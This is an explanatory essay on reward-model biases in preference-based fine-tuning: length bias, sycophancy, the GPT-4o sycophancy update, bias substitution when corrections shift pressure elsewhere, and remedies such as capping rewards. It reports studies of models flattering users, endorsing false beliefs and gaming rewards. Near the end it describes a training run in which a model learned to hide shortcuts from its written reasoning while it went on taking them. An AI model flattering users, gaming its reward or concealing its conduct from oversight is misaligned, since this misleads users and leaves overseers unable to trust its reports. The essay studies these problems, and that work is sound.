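A low correlation doesn't guarantee that answers will stay the same length during training. In 2026, Li, Lou and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B with Skywork-Llama-8B, one of those five reward models. Without length control, the model's answers to Arena-Hard-Auto grew from 1,139 to 2,374 tokens. The KL coefficient was only 0.001, so even a slight preference for length could have had a large effect. Training may also have produced kinds of answer that the correlation tests didn't include.

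Length is one of many features that distort rewards. *Patterning in Practice* (2026) corrects a reward model by giving some training comparisons more weight than others. Of the surface features examined, length had the strongest correlation with those weights, but the correlation was −0.23, so length accounts for only about 5% of their variation.

### When longer answers are worse

Length bias gives a measured quality the wrong weight. Raters can see length and are often right to value it, since a fuller explanation takes more words. Lamparth and colleagues note that some of the correlation between reward and length reflects real information, and cite evidence that the relationship flattens beyond about 100 tokens. But a reward model that favors extra words regardless of the question encourages padding where a sentence would have been enough. Baker describes a similar problem with a salesperson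 who earns the same commission whether or not a sale adds value.

Longer answers are evidence of crowding out only if accuracy, relevance or concision falls. Singhal and colleagues showed that length accounted for much of the reward, but they measured rewards and preferences, not accuracy, so their results don't show whether the answers got worse in other ways. *Style Outweighs Substance* found no correlation between AI judges' preferences and more concrete measures of alignment. This is a reason to distrust preference scores, but it doesn't prove that answers got worse on those measures.

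Training runs that measured other qualities directly give better evidence. In two cases, the rewarded qualities crowded out others. Lin and colleagues' training for helpfulness made biographies longer and less accurate, and training with Mahmoud and colleagues' rubrics lowered relevance, correctness and especially conciseness. But a fixed penalty for length also lowered accuracy on school mathematics, from 83.9% to 76.0% in Li, Cheng and colleagues' experiments, so some of the discouraged words were probably useful working.

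Qwen3-4B is a less certain case. Its AlpacaEval score, which corrects for length, fell after standard training, suggesting that its answers had become worse relative to their length. But their average length also grew from 737 to 1,993 tokens. If few of them were as short as the baseline's, the correction was based on little evidence. The larger Qwen3-8B's score rose despite a similar increase in length.

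Long answers may also contain more flattery. In *The Granularity Gap* (2026), which tested Google's Gemini models, AI judges tended to rate longer answers as more sycophantic. The correlation was only 0.18 overall, but reached 0.55 when users claimed authority. When users sought praise for themselves, it was −0.16, and the most flattering answers were short and effusive. This suggests the judges weren't simply mistaking length for flattery, since that would have raised the scores of longer answers for every kind of request.

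## Agreement with the user as a rewarded quality

Someone who believes that muscle turns into fat without exercise can tell immediately whether a chatbot agrees, but finding out who is right takes longer. People also like being agreed with. Agreement is therefore like the test score that determines a teacher's bonus, and accuracy is like the part of the job that is too hard to check. If the economic theory applies to language models at all, it should apply to sycophancy.

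Agreement and accuracy don't always conflict, though. Suppose that users who state a belief are right 80% of the time. The reference model accepts 90% of the right beliefs and 30% of the wrong ones, and answers correctly whenever it rejects a wrong one. If agreement then earns one point and β = 1, the optimal model's accuracy is as follows:

| | Share of messages | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
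|---|---|---|---|
| User is right | 80% | 90% | 96% |
| User is wrong | 20% | 70% | 46% |
| All messages | 100% | 86% | 86% |

A test of overall accuracy would show no change, even though the model now corrects fewer than half of the mistaken users. Evidence of a trade-off has to come from cases where the user is wrong, because more agreement alone doesn't prove one.

### What raters and reward models preferred

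Mrinank Sharma and colleagues at Anthropic, in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, tested five chatbots available in 2023. When a user questioned an answer with "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?", Claude 1.3 wrongly admitted to a mistake on 98% of questions. When a user suggested a wrong answer, even while saying they weren't sure, accuracy fell by up to 27%. Llama 2 had the largest drop and GPT-4 showed the smallest effects. Human feedback had shaped all five chatbots, so comparing them couldn't show whether the feedback caused this behavior.

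To find out what the feedback rewarded, the researchers studied 15,000 comparisons in which Anthropic's crowdworkers had picked the more helpful of two answers. GPT-4 labelled each pair on 23 features, such as which answer was more truthful or more empathetic, and the researchers used a regression to estimate how much each feature mattered with the others held constant. Matching the user's beliefs was consistently one of the best predictors of which answer the crowdworkers preferred, though not always the best. Truthfulness also made an answer more likely to be preferred. No feature changed that likelihood by more than about six percentage points.

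A more direct test used 266 misconceptions. For each one, Sharma and colleagues generated 4,096 answers that agreed with the user and kept the one a reward model scored highest. The reward model behind Claude 2 scored these answers above a correction that gave no explanation 95% of the time. When the correction explained why the user was wrong, it usually scored higher than the agreeing answer, but on the hardest misconceptions the agreeing answer still scored higher 45% of the time.

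Crowdworkers also tended to prefer the explained correction, but did so less reliably as the misconceptions got harder. They were judging someone else's mistake and couldn't look anything up, so their errors seem to come more from the general difficulty of judging accuracy than from a taste for flattery.

Optimising against the Claude 2 reward model had mixed effects. Using it to pick the best of up to 32 answers made the model less likely to adopt a user's wrong answer or repeat a user's mistake about who wrote a poem. During the reinforcement learning that produced Claude 2, however, the model repeated mistakes about poems more often, and its feedback on a text depended more on whether the user liked it. Some sycophancy was already present when reinforcement learning began, so pretraining and supervised fine-tuning had probably contributed to it, and reinforcement learning did not remove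 it. The reward model consistently selected less sycophantic answers when the researchers put a user's request for truthful answers before each conversation.

Three years later, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues at Meta re-examined what people's choices reward. In *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026), they had an AI judge label how far each answer validated the user and whether the user's claim deserved it. The table shows how often people preferred the more agreeable answer minus how often they preferred the less agreeable one, in percentage points.

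| User's claim | Anthropic's crowdworkers | Chatbot Arena | Community Alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| All claims | +10.6 | +8.6 | +1.5 |
| Valid, about facts | +14.5 | +14.2 | +4.1 |
| Contested, about morals or relationships | +14.7 | +19.6 | +3.3 |
| Invalid, about morals or relationships | +3.4 | +23.4 | −2.3 |

Bhattacharjee and colleagues conclude that the preference for agreement is weak and occurs mostly where agreement is appropriate. The second half doesn't fit Chatbot Arena, where the largest gap in their breakdown is for invalid claims. The third dataset, Community Alignment, contains choices from people in five countries, collected to study differences in values. Its gaps are small and sometimes negative, which suggests that the preference depends on who rates and what they are asked. This supports the view that better data could reduce the problem.

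A weak preference can still have a large effect after training, as the preference for longer answers did. Excluding ties, the more agreeable answer won about 59% of the time in the first two datasets, more often than the longer answer won in WebGPT.

### When optimisation increases agreement

A theorem from Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, gives the exact condition under which this happens. Take a prompt that contains a false belief, and let $A$ be 1 if an answer endorses the belief and 0 if it doesn't. With β as the coefficient of the KL penalty (they use the letter for its inverse), the optimal model $\pi^*$ satisfies

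$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi^*}[A] - \mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\text{ref}}}[A] = \frac{\mathrm{Cov}_{\pi_{\text{ref}}}\big(A,\, e^{r/\beta}\big)}{\mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\text{ref}}}\big[e^{r/\beta}\big]}.$$

This follows because the optimal model multiplies each answer's probability by $e^{r/\beta}$ and rescales, so its average of $A$ is $\mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\text{ref}}}[A\,e^{r/\beta}]$ divided by the denominator above. Subtracting the reference model's average leaves the covariance in the numerator. Training therefore increases sycophancy exactly when the reference model's endorsing answers have a larger average $e^{r/\beta}$ than its other answers.

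Let $p$ be the reference model's chance of endorsing the belief. Let $m_1$ be the average of $e^{r/\beta}$ among endorsing answers, and $m_0$ the average among the rest. The change in sycophancy is then

$$\frac{p(1-p)(m_1 - m_0)}{p\,m_1 + (1-p)\,m_0},$$

which is positive only if $m_1$ exceeds $m_0$. When optimisation is weak enough, this reduces to asking which group has the higher average reward.

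The theorem therefore predicts no increase in endorsement of false beliefs when corrections earn enough reward, and a few excellent corrections may be enough. Suppose the reference model endorses a false belief 30% of the time and always earns one point for it. Nine in ten corrections earn nothing, but one in ten explains the mistake well enough to earn two points. With β = 1, endorsement rises to 42%. With β = 0.25, optimisation is stronger and favours the best corrections, so endorsement falls to 7%. If the rare high scorers are flattering answers instead, stronger optimisation makes the problem worse, as with the slick answers in the earlier example.

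There is also no increase if the reference model never endorses the belief. Shapira and colleagues say that a model confident in its own knowledge, with $p$ close to 0, is effectively safe too, but this is true only if optimisation is mild. If the reference model endorses the belief 1% of the time, the reward for endorsing it is one point higher than for correcting it, and β = 0.1, the optimal model endorses it more than 99% of the time.

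The theorem takes the reward as given. To connect it to raters, Shapira and colleagues show that if the Bradley-Terry formula describes the raters' choices correctly, endorsing answers have the higher average reward exactly when

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\ln\frac{P(y_1 \succ y_0)}{1 - P(y_1 \succ y_0)}\right] > 0,$$

where $y_1$ is an endorsing answer and $y_0$ a correcting one. Because this is an average of log-odds, counting votes can give the wrong answer. If nine in ten endorsing answers get 60% of the votes against any correction, and the tenth is so bad that it gets 1%, endorsing answers win 54% of all votes. Yet their average reward is slightly lower than that of the corrections. Very weak optimisation would then reduce sycophancy. With β = 1 it would increase, because the optimal model can simply drop the bad answers.

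To test how often real reward models favour agreement, Shapira and colleagues used questions in which the user suggests an answer or challenges the model's first reply. For each question, a language model wrote 64 answers that supported the user and 64 that corrected the mistake, and three small open reward models scored them. Supporting answers had the higher average score on roughly 30% to 40% of prompts, and corrections on the rest. The two groups of answers came from different instructions, and Shapira and colleagues acknowledge that the reward models may have rewarded an encouraging style more than agreement itself. Also, not every prompt contains a real mistake. In one, the user asks for the model's favourite colour and suggests blue.

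They then had a different language model write several candidate answers, and used the reward model to pick the best. As the number of candidates grew, sycophancy increased on prompts where answers supporting the user had scored higher, and fell on the others. This is mostly what the mathematics predicts, since the same reward model had sorted the prompts and picked the answers. One model trained with reinforcement learning was also more sycophantic than the supervised model it started from, which is more informative. On questions with known answers, supporting a mistaken user means giving a wrong answer, so this is some evidence of crowding out, though from a single pair of models.

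### The smallest correction

Shapira and colleagues also derive a remedy. Among all models that are no more sycophantic than the reference model, they look for the one closest in KL divergence to the ordinary result of RLHF. Training produces that model if it subtracts a penalty from the reward of every answer that endorses a false belief. The penalty is

$$\lambda^* = \max\left\{0,\ \beta \ln\frac{m_1}{m_0}\right\}.$$

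In the example with β = 1, the penalty is 0.51 points and keeps endorsement at 30%. The penalty is zero when training wouldn't have increased sycophancy without it. Calculating a separate penalty for every prompt would take a lot of computation, so they also describe a version with one penalty for all prompts that contain false beliefs. This version prevents an increase in sycophancy only on average.

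They haven't tested this correction, although they cite an earlier experiment in which a penalty for agreement reduced sycophancy when a reward model picked the best of several answers. The harder problem is knowing which beliefs are false, since the penalty applies only to agreement with those. Judging that for millions of prompts would require much of the accuracy check that raters lack, and a developer who judged wrongly might penalise agreement with users who are right. The correction also leaves in place whatever sycophancy the reference model already had.

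Replacing human raters with an AI judge doesn't necessarily remove the reward for agreement, because the judge's instructions can favour it too. Bhattacharjee and colleagues asked Claude Opus to write grading rubrics for 20 values, such as supportiveness and empathy. The rubric for social harmony rewarded answers that "avoid contentious corrections even when the user is factually wrong". The researchers then trained copies of Llama 3.2 3B with these rubrics and with rubrics that favoured the opposite of each value. After 1,000 steps, the models agreed inappropriately 39.9% of the time on average with the original rubrics and 36.9% with the opposite ones, compared with 37.9% for a neutral rubric.

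The difference was only 0.3 points at step 10 and was still growing at step 1,000. Even so, it is small, given that the researchers picked values likely to cause sycophancy. Twenty values picked at random had effects in both directions. The result shows that a badly worded rubric can increase sycophancy, and developers can find and rewrite such rubrics.

### The GPT-4o update

Shapira and colleagues conjecture that sycophancy will be worse when the person who wrote the prompt also rates the answers, because that person may believe a false claim in the prompt. The high figure for invalid claims in Chatbot Arena fits this, since its voters judge answers to their own questions. However, the datasets also differ in many other ways. In April 2025, OpenAI added this kind of feedback to the training of GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT.

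According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the update included a new reward signal from users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, along with changes to memory and fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial by itself. The company's offline tests generally looked good, and the small group of users who tried the new version seemed to like it. None of the tests required before release measured sycophancy. Some expert testers said its behaviour "felt" slightly off, but OpenAI released the update because of the positive signals from users.

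The rollout began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. By Sunday there was clearly a problem with the model. Besides flattering people, it validated doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions. OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions that night. On Monday it began restoring the earlier version, which took about 24 hours.

OpenAI knew what it had added, what its tests had found and how the model behaved, but its account of the cause is an inference. Its "early assessment" is that the changes together made the model sycophantic. It believes they weakened the main reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check, and adds that user feedback "can sometimes favor more agreeable responses". OpenAI's shorter first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, had attributed the problem to too much focus on short-term feedback.

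This explanation closely matches the economic theory. But restoring the old version removed every change, so the recovery doesn't identify which change was responsible. Neither statement includes a comparison of versions trained with and without the thumbs ratings, or any figures for sycophancy or accuracy. The episode is good evidence that an update can make a model much more agreeable and still pass the developer's tests. It is weaker evidence that user ratings caused this, and no evidence about how much factual accuracy changed.

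OpenAI responded by adding tests for sycophancy to its release process and promising to block a release over problems such as hallucination, deception or a flawed personality, even if the user tests look good. It also promised to give more weight to its expert testers and to consider letting volunteers try some versions first. In its first statement, the company had said it would revise how it collects feedback and give more weight to users' long-term satisfaction.

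### How users rate agreement

*Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) reports three experiments that support OpenAI's suspicion about user ratings. In one, 800 people each described a real conflict from their lives and discussed it with a chatbot for eight rounds. The chatbot took the person's side in only half of the conversations. In the other two experiments, 1,605 people imagined being in a conflict and read a single reply.

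Across the experiments, people rated the sycophantic replies about 9% to 15% higher in quality. In the live chats and one of the other experiments, they trusted the sycophantic chatbot 6% to 9% more and were 13% more willing to return to it. After the live chats, people whose chatbot had taken their side were also 25% more convinced they had been right and 10% less willing to repair the relationship. A developer who rewarded high ratings like these would be rewarding sycophancy. Cheng and colleagues didn't train a model on the ratings, so the size of the effect on a model's behaviour is unknown. They also didn't include a neutral chatbot, so people may have lowered their ratings for criticism more than they raised them for praise, but the reward would favour agreement either way.

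Cheng and colleagues also found that 11 chatbots endorsed users' actions 49% more often than people did. One test used 2,000 Reddit posts by people who had asked whether they were in the wrong and been told by the community that they were. The chatbots sided with the poster in 51% of cases. The human rate was zero, but only because the researchers had chosen posts with that verdict. These results show that the chatbots agreed with users more than human judges would, and perhaps that they gave worse advice. They don't show a loss of factual accuracy, since a fact-checker can't settle whether someone behaved badly towards a friend.

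### Warmth and errors

The clearest evidence of lost accuracy comes from an experiment without any raters. In *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026) had GPT-4o rewrite 3,667 chatbot replies in a warmer style without changing their content. They fine-tuned five models on the rewritten replies, then asked questions about medicine, trivia, common misconceptions and conspiracy theories. The table compares each warm model with its original version on the same messages.

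| What the message contained | Increase in errors, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| The question alone | 7.4 |
| The question and a statement of sadness | 11.9 |
| The question and a wrong belief | 11.0 |
| The question, a wrong belief and an emotion | 12.1 |

The paper's abstract gives a range of 10 to 30 points, well above the 7.4-point average for plain questions. Still, all five models got worse. Since errors increased even when the user hadn't stated a belief, agreement with the user can't explain the whole increase.

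Ibrahim and colleagues ruled out several other explanations. Warm models gave shorter answers, but adjusting for length reduced the average increase in errors only to 7.0 points. Four of the five warm models did about as well as before on standard tests of general knowledge and school mathematics, so the training hadn't simply damaged them. When the researchers fine-tuned three of the models on the same conversations rewritten in a cold, direct style, the change in errors ranged from a 3-point increase to a 13-point decrease.

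This experiment fills a gap in the economic argument by showing that warmth and accuracy behaved as substitutes, perhaps because people who write warmly also tend to soften unwelcome truths, and models learn the two habits together. Rewarding warmth in such a model should lower accuracy even if no rater prefers a wrong answer. But Ibrahim and colleagues used supervised fine-tuning on example answers, so they didn't show that preference-based fine-tuning has this effect. They suggest, but didn't test, rewarding warmth and accuracy together or training on examples of warm but honest disagreement, such as a skilled therapist's replies.

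Warmth also seems to affect readers less than it affects models. In one experiment by Cheng and colleagues, whether the reply took people's side affected how right they felt and how willing they were to make amends, but a warm, human-like style had no significant effect on either.

### Differences between recent models

Bhattacharjee and colleagues tested 14 models on 3,298 messages designed to invite inappropriate agreement. Without any information about the user, the best model agreed inappropriately in 0.18% of its answers and the worst in 47.88%. Adding a paragraph about the user before the message raised this share in every model, by 7 percentage points on average. The increase was 21.4 points for GPT-4o Mini and 0.3 for Claude 4.6 Opus. It comes from information the model receives while in use and requires no further training.

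The newest models in that comparison, including Claude 4.6 Opus and Gemini 3.1 Pro, came out in February 2026, according to *Beyond Passing Tests* (2026), so the results don't cover models from the second half of the year, such as Claude Opus 5 and GPT-6 Sol.

The best models score close to zero for sycophancy, even though their developers presumably used preference-based fine-tuning too. This suggests that the problem is correctable. However, none of the test messages contains a claim that is simply valid, and the score doesn't count unwarranted disagreement, so a model that challenged everything its users said would get a perfect score.

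## What happens after one bias is removed

A developer who trains a model not to flatter, and then tests it only for flattery, won't notice if it has become quarrelsome. Correcting any single bias carries a similar risk, because changing the reward for one quality also shifts the qualities that tend to go with it. Lamparth and colleagues use the term "reward bias substitution" for cases where the correction works on the feature it targets, but training then exaggerates a different flaw. They cite a precedent from supervised learning, where networks that could no longer use one misleading cue came to rely on another.

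How much this problem weakens the view that distortion is an ordinary engineering error depends on how often the problem occurs and how much harm it does. Some corrections have clearly worked. For example, rescaling rewards stopped Qwen3-8B's answers from getting longer and still raised its scores.

### A penalty for long answers

Lamparth and colleagues trained Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct for 600 steps with β = 0.02. Their reward model was Skywork-Llama-8B. From its score $r$ for each answer they subtracted a penalty for length:

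$$\tilde{r} = r - \lambda\,\frac{\text{tokens}}{100}.$$

They set λ to 0, 4 or 8, and trained four models with different random seeds at each value.

| | No penalty | λ = 8 |
|---|---|---|
| Average length in tokens | 204 | 170 |
| Accuracy on open-ended trivia questions (TriviaQA) | 56% | 41% |
| Average confidence the model stated | 80% | 84% |
| How well confidence separated right answers from wrong (0.5 is chance) | 0.72 | 0.65 |

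Trivia accuracy ended 15 points below its starting level. Accuracy on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of academic knowledge, didn't change, and sycophancy didn't change significantly. The runs without a penalty changed neither trivia accuracy nor stated confidence, so the penalty meant to correct the bias caused the crowding out.

Lamparth and colleagues explain the result through hedging. Reward models tend to mark down answers that express doubt, and expressing doubt takes words, so a length penalty further discourages it. Fein and colleagues found strong evidence that reward models mark down doubt. All five reward models they tested, including Skywork-Llama-8B, preferred a wrong answer stated directly to the same wrong answer introduced with "I'm not entirely sure, but I think". When they put that phrase before the right answer instead, the reward models' accuracy at picking it fell by an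 average of 22.6%.

Yet reduced hedging explains only a small part of the change. Stated confidence exceeded accuracy by 24 points without the penalty and by 43 points with it, and 15 points of that 19-point increase came from the fall in accuracy. Dropping hedges alone would have raised stated confidence without lowering accuracy.

### Other explanations

The penalty may have removed useful words. A model that writes down what it remembers about a topic before answering may do better than one that answers at once. Picking a letter on a multiple-choice test needs less of this writing, which would explain why MMLU scores didn't fall. This explanation fits the drop in school mathematics that Li, Cheng and colleagues found under a fixed length penalty.

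This penalty was also severe. At λ = 8, an extra 100 tokens lowered an answer's score by 8 points. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, an answer that scores 8 points below another loses to it 99.97% of the time. With β = 0.02, each extra token would make an answer about 55 times less likely under the optimal model. The real runs stopped far short of that optimum, but they were moving towards very short answers.

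Lamparth and colleagues also did not fit the size of the penalty to the size of the bias. Skywork-Llama-8B may have had little length bias to remove, since it is one of the newer reward models that seem overcorrected. In that case, the penalty was mostly a new reward for brevity. However, training against Skywork-Llama-8B did double the length of Qwen3-4B's answers.

Every run also used the same small model, reward model and set of training prompts. Four seeds per setting make it unlikely that the results are due to chance, but a larger model that knows more trivia might lose much less accuracy when its answers have to be short.

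Two further training runs would help to separate substitution from the loss of useful words:

| Additional run | If the reward for confidence did the damage | If the missing words did the damage |
|---|---|---|
| No reward model, only a reward for answers of about 170 tokens | Trivia accuracy stays near 56% | It falls towards 41% |
| The same length penalty, with a reward model that no longer marks down hedging | Trivia accuracy stays near 56% | It falls towards 41% |

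Both explanations could be partly right, in which case accuracy would fall between the two predicted values. Repeating the runs with a larger model, a second reward model and a penalty matched to the measured bias would show how general the damage is.

### Outcomes that a fixed test can't tell apart

Lamparth and colleagues sort corrections by what happens to true value and to the other unwanted features, meaning features that add nothing to true value in themselves. In plain words, their categories are:

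| True value | Other unwanted features stay the same | Another unwanted feature changes |
|---|---|---|
| Rises | Success | Success with a side effect |
| Stays the same | No effect | Harmless substitution |
| Falls | Overcorrection | Harmful substitution |

The trivia result counts as harmful substitution here because confidence changed and accuracy fell. The label applies whichever explanation is right, so it doesn't establish that the pressure to write long answers turned into pressure to sound confident.

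Developers usually check a corrected reward model on a fixed set of answers, for example by counting how often it still ranks the better answer first. Lamparth and colleagues prove that no such score can distinguish between success, success with a side effect, substitution and overcorrection, even if the test includes the true value of every answer. The outcome also depends on the reference model that training starts from, which the test set contains no information about.

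An example in the style of their proof shows how this happens. Suppose a reward gives one point per unit of length, confidence and accuracy, but only accuracy has true value. A developer removes length from the reward. Let each quality have a variance of 1 in the reference model's answers, let confidence and accuracy be uncorrelated, and let β = 1. As in the linear-normal case earlier, the covariances determine how the averages move:

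| Correlation of length with confidence | Correlation of length with accuracy | Change in confidence after the correction | Change in accuracy after the correction | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.3 | 0 | +0.3 | Success |
| −0.3 | −0.3 | +0.3 | +0.3 | Success with a side effect |
| −0.3 | +0.3 | +0.3 | −0.3 | Harmful substitution |
| 0 | +0.3 | 0 | −0.3 | Overcorrection |

The four rows differ only in their reference model. They use the same reward, correction and test answers, so their test scores are identical.

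The example also shows that "redirecting" pressure is a loose description, because the reward for confidence stays at one point per unit after the correction. In the middle rows, long answers from the reference models express more doubt, so the old reward for length held confidence down, and confidence rises after the correction. In Holmstrom and Milgrom's terms, length and confidence are substitutes, so reducing the incentive for one increases effort on the other.

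The theorem shows that a good score can't guarantee success, but it doesn't show how often good scores mislead. It also assumes the test answers come from somewhere other than the reference model, as they do in the standard tests of reward models. A developer who sampled the test answers from the reference model could in principle use the formula for the optimal model to forecast the result. The forecast would still miss very rare answers, like the slick ones in the earlier example.

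Even with the right reference model, a test that only ranks answers doesn't measure the scale of the scores, which matters to training as much as β does. Removing a feature can increase or decrease that scale. Suppose a reward gives length half the weight it gives to each of confidence and accuracy, and length has a correlation of −0.6 with confidence and −0.4 with accuracy. Removing length increases the standard deviation of the scores by 26%. Compared with a correction that kept the original spread, this strengthens optimisation as much as cutting β by about a fifth.

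The choice of test answers can affect the correction as well as its evaluation. If a reward falls with length among short answers but rises with length among long ones, a developer who measures the bias on short answers will find a bias against length and correct it by rewarding length more. In one of Lamparth and colleagues' simulations, changing only the average length of the answers used to measure the bias turned a gain in true value into a loss.

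### Testing the trained model's own answers

Lamparth and colleagues prove that comparing the outputs of two models, one trained with the original reward and one with the corrected reward, is enough to identify the outcome of removing a bias. The proof is short because the possible outcomes consist only of changes in true value and in the listed features, and the comparison measures both.

They recommend either doing a short training run or using the corrected reward model to pick the best of several answers. They also recommend repeating this with at least two reference models from different families, and reporting accuracy, length, confidence and sycophancy each time.

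The difficult part is measuring true value. In mathematics, a developer can check the answers, but open-ended questions about health or history require the same slow accuracy check that raters couldn't do. The check takes less work here than it would in training, since a few hundred sampled answers may be enough, while training needs judgements on many thousands.

A comparison also covers only the features researchers measure. Lamparth and colleagues acknowledge that a clean result means only that there was no substitution among those features, and that training may have exploited something else. They also compare averages, which can hide changes. If a model became more confident on hard questions and less confident on easy ones, its average confidence could stay the same, although users would be worse off.

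### Re-testing two published corrections

Fein and colleagues' own correction edits a reward model without retraining it. A reward model first turns an answer into a long list of numbers, the vector $h$, and then computes a score from it. To find the direction in which length changes this vector, they average it over long correct answers, subtract its average over short correct answers to the same questions, and scale the difference to a length of 1. Calling the result $p$, they replace $h$ with

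$$h - \alpha\,(p^\top h)\,p.$$

Setting α = 1 removes the component of $h$ along $p$, so the score can no longer depend on it. The same procedure works for hedging, using pairs of answers with and without an expression of doubt. It also reduced a bias towards answers in particular list positions, but only in three of the five reward models.

After the correction for hedging, the reward models still scored the direct version higher on questions where they ranked the answers correctly, but they now scored the hedged version higher on questions they got wrong.

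A related test shows how easily a correction can go too far. Fein and colleagues added a label of low, medium or high confidence to correct answers, and checked whether each reward model preferred higher confidence on the questions it could answer correctly itself. The table gives the correlation between the two, where higher is better, as they removed more of the directions associated with the labels:

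| Reward model | No correction | α = 0.5 | α = 1 | α = 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Qwen-8B | 0.182 | 0.328 | 0.386 | 0.008 |
| AllenAI-Llama-8B | 0.271 | 0.332 | 0.102 | 0.055 |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | 0.350 | 0.353 | 0.129 | −0.005 |

Fully removing the preference for confidence doubled the correlation for one reward model and cut it by more than half for the other two, whose preference had contained more real information. No single removal strength suits all three models, but a developer who tries several can find one that does no harm.

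Applying the corrections for length, position and hedging together lowered average accuracy on RewardBench 2 only slightly, from 70.1% to 69.3%. But RewardBench 2 is a fixed test, so by Lamparth and colleagues' theorem this result can't rule out substitution. The more useful evidence comes from having each reward model choose the best of 64 new answers. On school mathematics, the length correction raised the average accuracy of the chosen answers from 62.1% to 62.8%. On AlpacaEval requests, it raised the length-adjusted win rate for four of the five reward models. However, Fein and colleagues derived the direction for that test from AlpacaEval answers instead of reusing the one from mathematics, so the method may need new examples for each kind of request.

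Lamparth and colleagues re-tested this method alongside a calibration method that Huang and colleagues published in 2025. The calibration method estimates how scores rise with length across a collection of answers and subtracts that trend. It worked very well on the bias it was designed to remove, reducing the average size of the correlation between score and length on AlpacaEval from 0.316 to 0.037.

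But that figure pools answers to different prompts. Among answers to the same prompt, the four newer reward models favoured shorter ones on AlpacaEval after the calibration, and three of the four had a stronger length bias than before. On school mathematics, all five reward models favoured longer answers, and the bias in the four newer ones had grown. The length-adjusted win rate fell for two reward models and rose for two others, and mathematical accuracy fell by 3.6 points for one.

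These corrections failed, but they are not clear cases of substitution. Nobody measured confidence or sycophancy in the chosen answers, so the losses could equally come from overcorrection. Fein and Lamparth also co-wrote both papers, so the re-test is less independent than it sounds, although they include their own method among those that reduced true value in some setting. The comparison is fairly encouraging for developers because the method that removed length bias within prompts usually improved the results. The method that removed it only from the pooled figure had mixed effects.

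Fein and colleagues could not fix sycophancy this way. They took questions that a reward model answered correctly and had the user suggest a wrong answer. The reward models then favoured the user's answer on 24% to 63% of those questions. Removing the direction for agreement couldn't reduce this without side effects, such as less agreement with users who were right. Reward models apparently represent deserved and undeserved agreement in much the same way, so removing one direction can't separate them.

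### What thirty published corrections measured

Lamparth and colleagues also surveyed 30 works on reducing bias in preference-based fine-tuning, and found none with enough evidence to establish a clean success:

| What the evidence includes | Works |
|---|---|
| A fall in true value in at least one setting | 5 |
| A rise in true value in the optimised model's answers, without the full check for side effects | 12 |
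| No measurement of true value in those answers | 13 |

Two of the five works in the first row are there because of the re-tests. For one of them, Fein and colleagues' method, the fall occurred in only one of five reward models.

This survey found gaps in the evidence, which should not be read as 30 failures. Twelve corrections raised true value as far as their developers could tell. If that measurement covered everything the designer cares about, an increase would be enough, because it would already account for any side effects. But developers usually estimate true value from win rates or a few accuracy tests, which can miss the damage. None of the 30 works measured the confidence of the optimised model's answers, even though a length correction is likely to change it.

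### Which flaw might come next

Substitution requires unwanted features to vary together, so a developer can look for likely side effects before training. Lamparth and colleagues did such a check on 14,375 answers from eight language models to Reddit posts whose authors had behaved badly, according to other users. Answers that took the author's side were on average 124.5 characters shorter than the others, after adjusting for the model and the post (95% confidence interval 108.9 to 140.0). The simple verdicts that the models gave separately had no reliable connection with the length of their answers.

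A length penalty in such conversations would therefore favour siding with the author. At roughly 4.5 characters to a token, the shorter answer saves about 28 tokens, which would be worth around two points with λ = 8. But whether the shorter answer is the more sycophantic one depends on the request. In the earlier tests of Gemini models, longer answers were usually more sycophantic, so a length penalty would more often discourage sycophancy. The Reddit answers show that the conditions for substitution exist, but the training runs with a length penalty produced no significant change in sycophancy, so the predicted side effect may not appear.

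Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) describes a small training run in which a penalty for taking shortcuts accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning. Open discussion of shortcuts in that reasoning fell by 61%, while the share of shortcuts the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. Signs of shortcuts in the model's solutions rose by 26%. In a comparable run where the penalty did not apply to the reasoning, open discussion stayed roughly constant. The penalty therefore probably taught the model to stop mentioning shortcuts, but not to stop taking them.

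## Weaker rewards as a remedy

A developer who can't predict the side effects of correcting a flawed reward could leave it alone and train less hard on it. Holmstrom and Milgrom similarly advise employers that a small bonus or even a fixed wage may be better than a large bonus when measured work competes with work that nobody can measure.

### Ways to weaken a reward

The simplest ways are to shrink every reward or to raise β. Multiplying every reward by a number $c$ changes the training objective to

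$$c\,\mathbb{E}[r] - \beta D_{\mathrm{KL}} = c\left(\mathbb{E}[r] - \frac{\beta}{c} D_{\mathrm{KL}}\right).$$

The $c$ outside the brackets doesn't affect which model is best, so multiplying the rewards by $c$ has the same effect as dividing β by $c$.

A cap on the reward works differently, because it removes the differences among answers above the cap and keeps the rest. In the earlier example, plain, polished and slick answers earn zero, one and two points, and are right 50%, 80% and 20% of the time. Capping the reward at one point removes the advantage of slick answers over polished ones:

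| β | Accuracy without a cap | Accuracy with a cap of one point |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 71% | 72% |
| 0.25 | 50% | 78% |
| 0.1 | 20% | 79% |

Changing β alone can't match this, since accuracy without the cap peaks at 72%, with β near 0.7. But to set the cap, the developer has to know the point beyond which extra reward no longer reflects extra value, because a cap of two points would change nothing.

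Developers can also stop training after fewer steps. Or they can skip the training and use best-of-n sampling, in which the model writes $n$ answers and the reward model picks one. Here a smaller $n$ means a weaker incentive. To see how far best-of-n moves the output from the reference model, let $u$ be the share of the reference model's answers that score below a given answer. If there are no ties, the winner of $n$ answers has density $nu^{n-1}$, whereas a single answer has density 1. The KL divergence is the average of $\log(nu^{n-1})$ over winners, which comes to

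$$D_{\mathrm{KL}} = \log n - \frac{n-1}{n}.$$

The last column below gives the β that would produce the same divergence in the linear-normal case, for a reward with variance 1.

| Answers to choose from | KL divergence | Equivalent β |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.64 | 0.89 |
| 16 | 1.84 | 0.52 |
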